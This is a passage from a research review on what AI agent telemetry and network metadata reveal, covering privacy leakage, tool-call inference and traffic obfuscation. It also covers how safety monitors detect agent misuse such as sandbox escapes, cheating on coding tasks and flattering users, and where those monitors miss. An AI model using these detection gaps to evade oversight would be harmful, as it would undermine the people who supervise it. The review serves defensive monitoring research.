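Results from browsing history may not apply to telemetry, because people visit a huge variety of websites while many agents rely on a few common tools. But telemetry can include exact times, and people may know when a colleague was working. The four recent studies do not show whether somebody could link real users' records once every identifier has been removed. Song, Wang and Martin come closest, but many people could share a browsing style, so recognising the style would not identify an individual.

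### What synthetic users cannot show

The users in PrivacyTrace were synthetic, so the observer had no social media posts to match against their travel dates and no staff lists to match against their occupations. The 35 correct answers out of 16,000 measure whether a model could produce an invented name or number from tool calls, after the researchers had tried to keep identifiers out of the tasks. They provide almost no evidence about the chance of identifying a real person by linkage, which doesn't require the name to appear in the record.

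Synthetic behaviour may also be too easy to interpret. In PrivacyTrace, the model that wrote each task and the model that played the user could both see the user's complete profile. Jeong and colleagues used prompts written specifically to reveal chosen traits. A real person's religion may have no effect on how they ask an agent to find a cheap flight. But they may also use an agent every day for a year and mention things that no researcher would think to include in a profile. It is therefore unclear whether the results overstate or understate how much can be inferred about real users.

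Another problem is that language models both produced and interpreted much of the behaviour. In PrivacyTrace, DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned the tasks, played the users, ran the agent and served as the main observer. It might have inferred who the users were from the same stereotypes it used to play them, such as how a retired nurse shops. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better as an observer, so DeepSeek's familiarity with its own output can't fully explain the results. But models from different companies may share the same stereotypes.

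Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people which agents they would probably use, which provides a partial check on the results for synthetic users. The first guess at a person's occupation was right 46% of the time, close to the 41% for synthetic users in the most exposed occupations. But the researchers had no record of which agents these people actually used, and the sample included only one teacher, one scientist and one legal worker.

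Duan and colleagues acknowledge that matching population statistics does not make behaviour realistic, and call for tests with consenting users. The most useful test for a safety service would collect several months of default telemetry from volunteers and ask them about their traits separately. An observer inferring those traits from the telemetry would then have to beat two baselines: guessing from population statistics, and guessing from the volunteer's name and employer, which the service may already know.

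## Exposing confidential facts and pending actions

Organisations have secrets apart from those of their staff. These include credentials, such as passwords and API keys; confidential facts, such as a planned takeover or an unpatched software flaw; and pending actions, which are things an agent is about to do, such as placing a bid. Researchers have inferred some confidential facts and some pending actions from metadata alone. In the studies of agents that leaked credentials, the leaks were in content.

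### Credentials and confidential facts

A credential is often a long random string, and metadata reveals very little about it. An API key of 40 random letters and digits, for example, holds about 238 bits of information. A record of the key's size gives its length, but if every key from that provider has 40 characters, the length reveals none of those bits. The closest precedent is the 2001 study of keystroke timing over SSH, in which timing data made searching for a password 50 times faster. That speedup corresponds to less than six bits, and an agent normally sends a key all at once instead of typing it.

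Agents leak credentials much more readily to someone who can read content than to someone who sees only metadata. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 exposed credentials. Debugging messages caused 73.5% of the problems in skills that exposed credentials by mistake. The skill prints a key while it runs, and the agent's software adds the printed text to the conversation with the model. Claude Code would normally send that text to a safety service only if the organisation had turned on a setting that shares content.

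In *CredLeakBench* (2026), agents running on seven models sent credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes when the user had not asked them to log in anywhere. Metadata might show that such a call took place, but not that it contained a password.

Confidential facts can also leak through messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes an agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent while confirming an appointment, though the confirmation itself disclosed nothing improper. In the paper's tests, messages between agents leaked sensitive data in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for final answers. The paper lists telemetry and logs as another channel, but its large-scale measurements do not cover that channel. A service with only metadata might notice an unusually large message, but could not read the diagnosis in it.

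Metadata has revealed confidential facts when there were few possible answers. Earlier experiments identified which illness a person had picked from a list, and which of 50 medical questions a person had asked. A takeover target is much harder to identify because it could be almost any company. Jeong and colleagues inferred prompts from the domains that research agents visited. They warn that observers could learn about mergers, product plans and funding strategies, but the prompts they tested came from public collections of search topics, not companies' secrets.

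Their guesses were also less accurate about a prompt's subject than about its purpose. For subject, they scored only 0.40 and 0.39 out of 1 with two of the agents tested, AutoGen and Browser-Use. An observer might therefore recognise research into an acquisition without identifying the target, unless the target's website was among the domains. None of these studies tested whether metadata reveals an unpatched flaw. Long hours of agent activity on one code repository could equally mean an urgent repair or a deadline.

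### Reconstructing a request from tool calls

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, tested whether the operator of a tool server could infer what a user had asked an agent to do. They describe what the operator sees as metadata, but it includes the arguments and results of each call as well as the tools' names and documentation. The operator therefore sees far more than a safety service that receives only metadata.

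IntentMiner uses a language model to examine each call separately. The model considers what the tool is for, then what the arguments add, then what the result adds. It then combines its conclusions about all the calls into one guess at the request. The researchers used ToolACE, a collection of artificial conversations, 1,043 of which involve tool calls. Three other language models judged whether each guess matched the real request.

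The guesses matched 73–86% of the time, depending on which of six models made them. They also contained 75–84% of the names and other specific entities in the requests. The match rate was on average about 17% higher than when the same models analysed the same records without IntentMiner's method, so much of the success seems to come from the records themselves.

The researchers then removed each of the three sources of information in turn, which lowered the match rate by 14–22%. Removing the arguments also lowered the share of entities recovered by 18–20%. For example, a user asked which languages people commonly speak in Brazil. Without the arguments, the model inferred only that the user wanted to know about the languages of "a specific country", and perhaps whether Portuguese was one of them.

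Yao and colleagues did not test an observer that sees only metadata (tool names and call order), so their results do not show how well one would do. When Duan and colleagues tested whether such an observer could infer personal traits, it did worse than guessing.

In some cases the operator hardly needs to infer anything. In one example, a lawyer is preparing for a negotiation and the tool call's arguments list the client's requirements in order of priority, so the tool server receives the negotiating position directly. In another, a user plans to invest in a bank and asks for its financial ratios and a credit-risk assessment. IntentMiner inferred that the user was considering an investment or a loan, but it had the bank's identifier and the figures to work from.

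The dataset contains few sensitive requests. Only 204 of its 11,300 conversations include the word "health", and some of those are about the environment. The study also assumes that one server handles every call made for a request, which would not be true of an agent using tools from several companies.

### Calls that the agent never needed

Some agents save time by making tool calls before they know whether they will need the results. If the agent then takes a different course, it ignores the result, but the tool's operator has already received the call. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) give that name to a speculative call that an outside observer could see before the agent abandoned it.

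In one example, a tenant asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law and uses the result. It also searches for available flats and looks up interest rates on personal loans, in case the tenant asks about those next. The tenant never mentioned moving or borrowing, but the operators of the flat-search and loan-rate tools have records suggesting the tenant is considering both.

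To measure the leak, the researchers gave each task a hidden sensitive label and had a language model pick the label from the calls that reached outside tools. The table shows how often the model was right. "Rewritten" means the agent's software replaced sensitive arguments with generic ones before sending the call, and "local substitute" means the software used a trusted internal tool instead of an outside one.

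| Test | Guessing | No speculation | Speculation | Rewritten | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, fixed plans | 3.3% | 44% | 97% | 53% | 42% |
| 30 tasks, plans by a language model | 3.3% | 34% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| 150 tasks, plans by a language model | 0.7% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

The first test isolates the effect of ghost calls, because the calls the agent needs are the same with and without speculation. The effect is much smaller when a language model makes the plans. In the largest test, the difference between 8.0% and 10.4% is borderline statistically significant. Ghost calls can reveal a great deal, but these results don't show how much they would add in ordinary use.

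Mohammadi and colleagues propose Speculative Tool Privacy Contracts, which are rules that the agent's software applies before sending a call. The software can send the call unchanged, rewrite it, use a local substitute, wait until the agent needs the call, or block it. Cleaning up afterwards does not help, because the outside operator already has the call. In the first test, the model was still right 97% of the time when the software removed sensitive text only after the agent had chosen its plan.

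The rules had little measurable effect on task success, which was about 79% with either rewriting or local substitutes, 78% with unprotected speculation and 83% without speculation. These differences were within the margin of error. The effect on speed was clearer. With a real search service, the median task took 8.39 seconds without speculation, 7.94 with it, 8.04 with rewriting and 8.45 with local substitutes, which therefore eliminated the time saving. Turning speculation off would have added less than half a second per task, although speculation saved more time, 12.3%, when each task used several tools at once.

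The 0% scores for local substitutes are less impressive than they look, because the prototype kept the substitute's answer even if the agent turned out to need the call. Outside operators therefore often received nothing. The rules also depend on software that correctly labels sensitive arguments, and the prototype's labels agreed poorly with those of a stronger model (F1 of 0.10).

The test most relevant to a safety service used the agent's own log, which contained tool names, rounded durations, the rules' decisions and a 20-character summary of each argument. Across twelve sets of rules, an observer of this log identified the label 24% of the time on average, compared with 26% for an observer who saw the full calls. An observer of network traffic was right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

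Claude Code's default telemetry has tool names but no argument summaries, so it falls between the log and the network traffic in how much it reveals. In a small test of nine tasks, the observer identified three labels from tool names alone and all nine when it also had the arguments. Even a very short summary of an argument may therefore reveal much more than the tool's name.

Ghost calls could also mislead a safety service. On average, agents never used 82–89% of their speculative calls. If the telemetry did not mark them as speculative, the service might conclude that a tenant was looking for a loan when the agent had only guessed that they might look for one.

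### What early recognition is worth

A competitor who recognises a pending action early may be able to act first. As an illustration, Dangol describes an agent that looks for a sanctions-screening service and then contacts services for payment settlement and contract review. This pattern suggests that somebody is preparing a cross-border deal, even if every message is encrypted. The inference depends on knowing what the services do, as a safety service that receives tool and agent names often would.

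Dangol also measured how useful such recognition could be to an observer who can act on only a limited number of runs. The observer uses metadata to choose the runs most likely to be of a valuable type. The capture ratio compares this choice with a random choice and a perfect one:

$$\kappa = \frac{J_{\text{metadata}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{perfect}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $J$ is the total value of the chosen runs. A ratio of 0 means the metadata gave no advantage over choosing at random, and 1 means the observer chose perfectly. On the 270 real runs, the ratio was 0.63 when the observer had metadata for whole runs and 0.41 when it had metadata for only the first fifth of each run.

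If 30 of the 270 runs are of the valuable type and the observer can choose 30, a random choice would include about three valuable runs. The observer would find about 20 with a capture ratio of 0.63 and about 14 with a ratio of 0.41. The lower figure is more relevant to pending actions, because the agent has usually acted by the end of a run.

The capture ratio can differ from classification accuracy because it depends only on the runs the observer chooses. If every valuable run is worth the same and the observer can choose exactly as many runs as there are valuable ones, then

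$$\kappa = \frac{P - b}{1 - b}$$

where $P$ is the precision among the chosen runs and $b$ is the base rate. In the example, $b$ is one in nine, so a ratio of 0.41 corresponds to a precision of about 48%. Dangol's classifier labelled only 37% of all runs correctly even after three-tenths of each run. The observer does better on its chosen runs because it can ignore the ones it is unsure about.

The capture ratio can also be low when accuracy is well above chance. In a simulation with some protections in place, the classifier still labelled 42% of runs correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but the capture ratio was only 0.12 because the protections had made the classifier's most confident predictions much less reliable. A company that tested only overall accuracy could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a competitor might gain.

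The ratio is also based on the assumption that the type of job determines its value. A competitor may recognise that an agent is preparing a bid without knowing whether the contract is worth €5,000 or €5 million. In Dangol's simulation, the ratio fell from 0.86 when type fully determined value to 0.01 when the two were unrelated. The advantage also shrinks if several competitors recognise the same opportunity, since they have to share it.

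Choosing the right runs does not guarantee that an observer can profit from them. Dangol showed that this was possible in a closed test environment, but did not test it against agents in commercial use. The risk is greatest for recurring workflows, the only kind the classifier recognised reliably.

### How a safety service differs from a hostile observer

A safety service often has more informative records than an eavesdropper, but the customer knows who holds them and can limit their use by contract. The customer can also audit the service, sue it or stop sending records. These measures make misuse less likely, but the records still reveal just as much to anyone else who obtains them.

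An attacker may steal the records. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a theft from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company that OpenAI used. The attacker exported data including names, email addresses, approximate locations, and user or organisation identifiers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the stolen data to write convincing phishing messages, even though it included no prompts, answers or records of API use.

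A safety service's records could be more revealing than Mixpanel's. An attacker who had tool names and times as well as email addresses might learn who handles a company's payments and when. The harm depends partly on how soon the attacker gets the data. Two-week-old records are of little use for outbidding an agent, but they could still expose a takeover that takes months to negotiate.

Employees of the service may be able to read records as they arrive, which makes pending actions more vulnerable. El Yagoubi and colleagues list malicious insiders with legitimate credentials as a threat, and Jeong and colleagues mention a company's own IT monitors. Neither study measured how often insiders misuse telemetry. A contract can forbid employees to trade on what they see, but the customer may be unable to tell if they do.

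A court or government agency may also demand the records. A contract between the service and its customer cannot generally override a valid legal order, but the contract may require the service to tell the customer about the demand when the law allows. The service cannot hand over prompts it never received, but it could still have to disclose that a certain account used a payment tool at a certain time.

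Jeong and colleagues suggest that internet providers or data brokers could sell what they learn from agents' traffic to competitors. A contract could forbid a safety service from selling this information but still let it use the records to improve its products or publish industry statistics. Removing customers' names might not protect them. If only three companies in an industry use a specialised tool, two of them could infer from a sudden rise in its use what the third is doing.

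## What a monitor can detect without content

A safety service detects misuse and malfunction using the same records that could expose a company's plans. It has to pick out a few harmful runs from a much larger number of harmless ones, many of which use the same tools in a similar order.

### Finding misuse in encrypted traffic

The dataset *ANT*, published in October 2026, offers a direct test of whether metadata can do this. It contains encrypted traffic and the agents' own logs from 3,114 runs of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 20 tasks. Seventeen tasks were ordinary work, such as fixing bugs, answering questions from the web and checking scientific claims. The other three were misuse: writing code for known attack techniques, trying to break out of a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), and attacking a deliberately vulnerable website.

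The researchers trained 13 existing traffic classifiers on features such as the size, direction and timing of packets, after masking the addresses. They tested the classifiers on 209 runs, 20 of which were malicious. The table shows five of the classifiers, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs found (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
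| Calling every run harmless | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

Because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless, a program that never raises an alarm would be 90.4% accurate, so high accuracy alone means little. All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but AWF only matched that program, and seven classifiers found fewer than half of the malicious runs. The most accurate, Tik-Tok, labelled 98.1% of all runs correctly.

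Detection depended on the kind of misuse. Four classifiers found nearly all the attacks on the website but none of the malicious code generation or sandbox escapes. Scans and hostile requests sent to a website produce distinctive traffic, but an agent writing malicious code exchanges much the same messages with its model as one writing ordinary code, and encryption hides the difference. Tik-Tok and three other classifiers did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse, so the traffic must contain some signal. The researchers point to repeated attempts to get around restrictions, extra model calls and changes of strategy.

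The test was easier than real monitoring because the researchers divided the runs of each task between training and testing, so the classifiers had already seen traffic from all three misuse tasks. They may have learned to recognise those tasks, which would not help them detect a new kind of attack. The traffic also can't show whether somebody has permission, so a security team testing its own website would set off the same alarms as an intruder.

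Claude Code's telemetry shows which tool calls failed. This might help a safety service detect an agent that keeps trying to escape a sandbox, but an agent struggling with an ordinary bug also fails repeatedly. If an agent were writing malicious code, the default telemetry would show the same calls to Edit and Bash as any other coding job.

### What happens when misuse is rare

Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.011. In the test, 17 of its 19 alarms were correct, but about one run in ten was malicious, presumably a far higher share than a real service would encounter.

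Suppose that one run in 1,000 is malicious and a service checks 100,000 runs. The classifier would flag 85 of the 100 malicious runs. It would also flag about 1,100 of the 99,900 harmless runs, so only about 7% of flagged runs would be malicious. Flagged runs would still be roughly 70 times more likely than average to be malicious, which could help the service choose which runs to investigate, but most of those investigations would involve people who had done nothing wrong.

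The 7% precision is a rough estimate. With two false alarms in 189 harmless runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 4%, which would put precision between 2% and 40% at the same recall. The recall is also uncertain, because 17 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 62% to 97%. Even the classifiers with no false alarms might do badly, because a true false-positive rate of nearly 2% could produce none in a test of this size, and almost all of their alarms would then be false.

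### Recognising ordinary work

A service that knows what an agent normally does may notice when the agent does something else. *ANT* therefore also tested whether the classifiers could name the scenario, choosing from four kinds of ordinary work and cybersecurity misuse. Accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727. General questions made up about a third of the dataset, so always choosing that scenario would score about 0.33.

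The classifiers often confused general questions with the assessment of scientific evidence. Across all 13, they mislabelled 35% of the evidence runs as general questions. Both tasks involve searching, reading and writing an answer. A service looking for a change of purpose could therefore miss a switch from one kind of research to another.

Retraining eight classifiers on only the traffic from model calls raised their average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while retraining them without that traffic lowered it by 4.3 points. This is encouraging for safety services because their records normally mark each model call, although the records contain totals rather than packets.

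Recognising individual steps was harder. The researchers used the logs to divide the traffic into steps, labelled the steps with a language model, and grouped the labels into 47 types, such as searching, reading files and attempting a database attack. Eight classifiers named the right type 35.5–46.2% of the time, compared with 25% for always answering "search". The ten most common types made up 72% of the test steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers, so the classifiers usually missed the rare steps that might matter most to a safety service.

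Tool names would settle some of these cases. In Claude Code, a web search goes through the model's provider, so its traffic looks largely like a model call, while fetching a page produces a separate download. An eavesdropper has to infer from the traffic which tool the agent used, but a telemetry record can list WebSearch or WebFetch.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

An organisation may first need to know which agents its staff are running. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) examines this problem on Windows computers and argues that network monitoring misses too much. When an agent uses a model on the same laptop, the traffic between them never leaves the laptop. Monitoring the company's network also misses laptops that connect from elsewhere, and some connections now encrypt even the hostname. The paper also objects that inferring topics from traffic comes uncomfortably close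 to reading the content.

Behaviour alone was not enough to detect agents on the computer itself either. Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but use different services. For example, one script might contact a language model every few seconds and run commands, while its twin contacts a software library and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same label, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

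The researchers' own detector also uses identity, such as the remote service's name or address, but doesn't read prompts or files. They compared it with simpler rules on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were twins. The table counts a detection if it occurred in at least three of five repetitions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) |
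|---|---|---|
| Program has a known agent's name | 0 | 0 |
| Script or similar program has a secure web connection and runs a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program has a secure web connection and runs a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Researchers' detector | 12 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The detector's perfect score overstates its reliability, because the researchers had corrected the detector after it failed on some of these cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts, the detector found it only 15 times.

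Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated services. The detector could recognise a connection to such a provider only while Windows had the provider's name cached, for five minutes at most. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept one connection open. The detector also missed agents that ran for five seconds, ran inside a virtual machine or reached their model through an unknown relay.

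The researchers say a more sophisticated behavioural detector might distinguish agents from ordinary programs by the timing of streamed answers, but they did not test this. Such a detector still could not tell exact twins apart. Identity information is also limited. In the clinic's laundry payment, knowing which payment service the agent used would not reveal a false account number.

### What arguments and results add

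The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between detectors that use signals derived from a run and monitors that retain the run's meaning and often have a language model judge it. To measure how much the meaning adds, researchers need to give a detector the same runs both as derived signals and with their meaning retained.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares two versions of a detector on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The sessions covered 80 tasks, such as managing files and calendars. The attacks changed a tool's arguments, its results or both. One version of the detector received tool names, the lengths of results and a number computed from the arguments. The other received the text of the arguments and results. Each version's score is the area under its ROC curve, so guessing would score 0.5.

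| What the detector received | Tasks also seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The detector that used metadata performed well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task, and which tasks had many attacks in the training data. The same weakness may have inflated the misuse scores in *ANT*. A different classifier, which used content, reached 0.975 on new tasks.

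The design of the attacks probably exaggerates the gap. They mainly changed what the agent sent or received and left the choice of tools alone, so metadata was unlikely to reveal them. An attack that made the agent send an extra email might be easier to detect. The metadata also lacked times, token counts and errors, which a safety service would often have. In addition, all the attacked sessions used one model, while the normal ones used eight. Zavrak could not rule out that the detector with content recognised that model's style as well as the attacks.

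Access to content was also not enough to detect some attacks. In one test, the detector found 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the text. A monitor may need information about which file the user asked for before it can detect that the new path is wrong.

False alarms were a problem even with access to content. The classifier that scored 0.975 detected 92.7% of attacks but also flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the classifier's alarms would be for real attacks.

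Some systems that aim to collect little data still rely on content. *TraceAegis* (2025) notes that prompts and reasoning are often unavailable for confidentiality reasons. It therefore uses tool records collected at a gateway, but these include each tool's input and output. According to Zavrak, the system achieves an F1 score above 0.94, but somebody must first prepare labelled templates for each kind of job.

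### Malfunctions that disrupt a run

Metadata may be better suited to detecting malfunctions than attacks. Zavrak describes two earlier detectors that used OpenTelemetry traces. One used 16 features of each trace to detect silent failures and caught up to 98% of cases. The other was designed to detect attacks and raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. The detectors used different data and served different purposes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

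A malfunction that disrupts a run often shows up in totals. Without reading any files, a safety service could notice repeated failed edits, like those that prolonged the runs of Google's Gemma. It could also notice a tool call that never returned or an agent that suddenly used ten times as many tokens as usual.

An agent can also make a serious mistake without visible disruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. If the deletion had gone ahead, Claude Code's default telemetry would have recorded only a successful tool call.

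### Comparing an action with the user's request

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model, called the classifier, to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead without the user's approval. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including their arguments. Anthropic first removes the agent's explanations and the tool results.

Anthropic chose this combination after testing alternatives. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision. It did not publish scores for these alternatives, so the size of the differences is unknown.

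The final system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Even people who read the full text might disagree about such a case.

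Facts about an agent's environment also helped to detect attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by telling it more about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A command that sends code to a repository may not show whether the repository is public, which can make the difference between routine work and a serious leak.

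Access to content does not help a reviewer who does not read it carefully. In the same article, Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject an agent's commands. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

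### False alarms with almost everything visible

Uber's monitoring system receives far more data than telemetry with default settings provides. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day and collects prompts, the agent's reasoning, tool arguments and results, and details of the installed software. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary security software, which records events such as file writes, cannot tell whether an agent is stealing credentials or saving a configuration file. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a work ticket, but the agent reads the user's login keys and contacts an outside website. The mismatch between the request and these actions is the evidence of an attack.

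In a test with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones, the system found 28 of the malicious tasks (66.7% recall) and raised no false alarms. Recall fell to 57.1% when the system could not inspect the source code of tools, and to 58.5% when it had no information about known attacks. Removing company policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues did not test a version with only metadata, so the experiment measures the value of extra context but not of content as a whole.

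The results were more mixed in real use, where human analysts judged 34% of alerts to be true and malicious, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. The middle group came mainly from Uber's security teams testing its defences. Many of the false alarms came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as analysing large codebases. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it had flagged.

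The most common true alerts were for exposed credentials, which metadata reveals very poorly. Uber later added a check that searches prompts for text resembling a password or key before the agent sends them. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The check needed only a fixed pattern, not a language model to judge the user's intentions, but it still had to read the prompt.

### What visible reasoning adds

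Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a motive that the action does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read this reasoning with monitors that read only actions and final answers. It uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments, covering problems such as cheating on coding tasks and flattering the user. In almost every setting, the monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better. Extra computing time also helped a monitor more when it could read the reasoning.

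Some of the tests favour reasoning by design. In one type, the researchers change something in the model's environment and ask whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. The model may give the same answer whatever led to it. A safety service that is only meant to stop an agent from deleting a database may not need to know the motive. OpenAI cautions that the results may not generalise to misbehaviour in real use.

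*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only actions did much worse than those that read the reasoning or all messages. In some examples, the model shortened or omitted the explanation in its final answer, which left monitors that read only actions with less evidence.

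In both studies, the monitors that couldn't see the model's reasoning could still read the text of its actions, so a service with only metadata would have even less information. Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Claude Code's telemetry omits reasoning anyway.

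## Ways to reduce what metadata reveals

An organisation that wants its agents' metadata to reveal less first has to decide whom to protect it from, because a measure that works against an internet provider may do nothing to limit what the safety service learns. The organisation can disguise network traffic so that onlookers, such as an internet provider, learn less from it. To limit what the safety service learns, it can send the service a smaller record or let the service run checks on data that the service cannot read.

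### Disguising traffic from onlookers

Dangol matches each kind of information in an agent's traffic with a countermeasure:

| What the traffic shows | Countermeasure | Dangol's term |
|---|---|---|
| identifiers of the agents | a new identifier for every interaction | unlinkability |
| size and timing of messages | padding to a fixed size, and sending in batches on a fixed schedule | metadata minimisation |
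| number and direction of messages | constant-rate dummy traffic in both directions | cover traffic |
| which agent somebody looked up | a private way to search the registry | discovery privacy |

Batching holds each message until the next scheduled time, so the gaps between messages no longer reflect how long a model or tool took. With constant-rate dummy traffic, the agent sends meaningless messages whenever it has nothing real to send, so every job produces the same number of messages.

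To define complete protection, Dangol uses an indistinguishability test. An observer names two workflows, and a fair coin decides which one runs. The observer sees the traffic and has to say which it was. The observer's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = |2\Pr(\text{correct}) - 1|$$

An observer who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The formula takes the absolute value because an observer who was always wrong could reverse every answer. Protection is complete only if the advantage is 0 for every observer and every pair of workflows.

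One unprotected signal can be enough to reveal what an agent is doing. Suppose an agent disguises its identifiers, sizes and times perfectly but sends no dummy traffic. Paying a bill always takes seven messages, while checking an insurance claim takes seven half of the time and nine otherwise. An observer who sees nine messages knows it was the claim, and one who sees seven should guess the bill. This strategy is right 75% of the time, an advantage of 0.5, and better padding would not reduce it.

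Protection fails the test if even one pair of workflows can be distinguished. A company whose agents all do similar jobs might still be fairly safe with protection that fails the test.

### What the protections achieved and what they cost

Dangol applied the protections to the traffic from the 270 real runs. A capture ratio of 0 again means that metadata did not help an observer choose which runs to act on.

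| Protection | Accuracy relative to chance | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 times | 0.63 |
| New identifiers | 6.0 times | 0.61 |
| Padding and batching | 4.2 times | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.5 times | about 0 |

New identifiers alone made almost no difference because the classifier could still use sizes and times. They mattered once padding and batching had removed those clues. With all three protections, the classifier got about 15 runs right, where guessing would get 30. Dangol counts this as reaching chance, but the shortfall is too large to be bad luck and may come from how the test divided the runs between training and testing.

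The two protections were enough here without dummy traffic partly because Dangol had merged the streamed pieces of each step, so the number of messages carried little information. The bandwidth figures come from Dangol's simulated workflows, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The classifier in this test was trained on protected traffic.

| Protection | Accuracy | Data sent, relative to no protection |
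|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1.0 times |
| Rounding sizes up to a power of two | 99% | 1.5 times |
| Bursts of dummy messages | 98% | 1.2 times |
| New identifiers, padding and batching | 37% | 4.9 times |
| Constant-rate dummy traffic | 23% | 16.2 times |
| The same, with new identifiers | 17% | 16.2 times |

The low-overhead protections achieved almost nothing, and reducing an observer's accuracy to chance took 16 times the data. That may be acceptable for a small job like the clinic's laundry payment, which would grow from about 190 kB to about 3 MB. Delay may be the greater problem, because a short job has to look like a long one. In a live test of constant-rate traffic, Dangol measured about 11 times the usual delay.

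Protection also depends on what other organisations do. In a simulation, accuracy was still 91% when half of the agents' operators had adopted new identifiers, padding and batching, and 79% when three-quarters had. An early adopter might therefore send extra data but gain little privacy.

### What Oblivious HTTP and mix networks hide

Oblivious HTTP is an internet standard that separates who sends a request from what it contains. A relay can see who sent the request but cannot read it, and a gateway can read the request but cannot see who sent it. This works only if the two do not share that information. The standard does not require either to pad or delay messages.

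Dangol ran A2A over Oblivious HTTP, and the registry could no longer be used to tell what kind of agent somebody was looking for. But someone observing the traffic could still identify the workflow 65% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Padding and batching reduced this to 52%, and adding constant-rate dummy traffic and new identifiers reduced it to 30%. The remaining signal came from tiny timing differences, which probably arose because every part of the test ran on one computer.

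A mix network sends messages through several relays, which delay and shuffle them and add dummy traffic, so an observer inside the network cannot easily match senders with recipients. Dangol compared Nym, a working mix network, with other connections. All four tests below used new identifiers.

| Connection | Accuracy | Time per workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted web connection | 92% | 0.26 seconds |
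| Tor | 65% | 5.89 seconds |
| Nym | 73% | 8.26 seconds |
| Padding and batching | 32% | 1.62 seconds |

Nym is a mix network, which hides the route between two agents, and these results do not show that it failed to do so. The observer was at the edge of the application, where it could still see the number and size of the agent's messages. A mix network suits an organisation that mainly wants to conceal whom it deals with.

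### Why the safety service still receives the facts

These measures don't limit what the safety service learns from telemetry. The agent's software writes each record from data about the run, and the service decrypts the record when it arrives. Padding could hide the size of the clinic's contract from someone watching the network, but the telemetry would still include the true size. Oblivious HTTP could hide the clinic's internet address from the service, but the record might contain the office manager's email address.

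### Sending a smaller record

The organisation can change the record before sending it. Duan and colleagues suggest disguising queries, exposing less of each tool call and keeping sessions separate. They also recommend deleting records sooner. They say the effectiveness of the suggested defences is untested. The table applies similar ideas to metadata.

| Change | Example | What the service loses |
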